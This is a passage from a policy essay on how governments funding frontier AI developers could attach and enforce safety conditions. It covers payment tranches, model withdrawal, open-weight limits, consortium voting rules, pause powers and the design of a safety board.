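|---|---|---|
| Withhold the fourth tranche | Puts pressure on the developer to repair the model | May affect the next model, but not existing copies |
| Require a repair | Protects every user of the service | Protects only people who install the new version |
| Restrict access | Can exclude risky customers or block some requests | Works only on servers whose owners cooperate |
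| Withdraw the model | Possible if the contract or the law allows it | Impossible for copies that people have downloaded |
| Claw back earlier payments | Recovers money and adds pressure to repair | Recovers money only |

A funder with a contractual right to withdraw a hosted model could achieve much the same result as the US government did with Fable, provided the developer complied or a court acted quickly.

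With open weights, the state can only limit the damage. It can warn power companies about the weakness, refuse to run the model on public machines, and ask large hosting companies to remove it. These steps don't stop anyone from using a copy of the model to attack a network.

The state may itself have encouraged developers to release untested models, since several public programmes expect them to publish their weights. A developer might publish a version after each tranche of funding to show its progress, before evaluators have finished testing it. A funder that wants open models should therefore require a test before each publication as well as before each payment, and excuse the developer from publishing a model that fails.

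### When the funding states disagree

A single government can decide for itself whether a failed test is serious enough to stop a model, but a consortium needs a voting rule. Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution. He thinks any of them could lead to gridlock or leave the US government outvoted, so he expects the US to keep the final decision. Decisions would then be quick, but an ally that objected to a release could only complain or leave.

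In a consortium without a dominant member, whether a model is released can depend on the default when a vote is inconclusive. Suppose five states hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of the votes. If a release needs two-thirds in favour, the largest state can block it alone, because the others have only 60%. If stopping a release takes two-thirds, even the two largest states together can't do it, because they have only 65%. Hastings-Woodhouse's board follows the more cautious rule, under which the project stops unless a supermajority wants to continue. But in a consortium, a large member could abuse that rule to protect one of its own companies from competition.

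A compromise would let any member order a short pause and require a majority to extend it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar rule for the project's staff. Any technical employee could halt a training run but would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage. A government could do the same, but a pause of a few days would do limited harm.

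The way a project is funded can also make disagreements harder to resolve. Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. He expects the United States to tempt individual members away with data centres or exemptions from export controls. To hold the group together, he suggests that members commit most of their resources so that a departing state can't take them back. This might well keep the project alive, but it would also stop a government from withholding its share over a safety failure. A state should probably agree to this only if it gets a vote on release.

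Once members have the weights, any one of them could also undermine a joint decision. Abecassis and colleagues think that differences between member states would make it harder to keep the technology from others, and they see this as an advantage over control by one country. With a dangerous model it would be a weakness, because one member could publish the weights even if all the others had decided to wait.

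### Would the leading developers sign?

The best-funded developers can turn down a grant that comes with a veto. But governments could offer things that investors can't, such as land, building permits and protection from foreign intelligence services. Belfield thinks companies may need help from security agencies to reach the highest levels of protection, so that help could be a valuable offer. Priority access to chips would be even more valuable, but a government that kept chips from everyone else would be relying on its legal powers more than its money.

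Developers also fear that a stop would delay them while their competitors carried on. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops take effect only after a set number of developers have signed. This would reassure a developer that was willing to sign but afraid to go first, though it would do nothing about one that never signed. They accept that a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work abroad, and they think lasting oversight will need legislation.

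Building a new developer would avoid the problem of refusal, but Leicht's cost estimate is about four times what OpenAI raised in March 2026, and he doubts governments will pay it. For now, safety conditions on public money are most likely to bind developers well behind the frontier.

### Would the state put safety first?

All these clauses depend on the state wanting more caution than the developer does, but in the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single American project could adopt strict limits without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. It would still have Chinese competitors, and she recognises that fear of losing to them could lead it to accept some risk of catastrophe.

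She proposes keeping the people who judge safety apart from those who want results. Civilian experts would lead the board, and a separate team would estimate the risks without having to manage them. She takes part of the design from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, whereas her board would have the power to stop work. A government in a hurry might not agree to grant that power, and Congress could later take it away.

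Centralising development would also give the government a lot of power. Belfield estimated in 2024 that his partnership could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one. He judges an allied project to be safer and more resistant to misuse than a private or purely national one, but the least feasible of the three. He also calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety, so it couldn't decide how the government used the model. This would keep the board from becoming too powerful, but it wouldn't limit the government's power.

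A single project would also make the safety conditions harder to enforce, because the government would have no other teams to fall back on, whereas South Korea does. The government could fund two developers and give them the same tests. But Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and few coalitions could afford two at that price.
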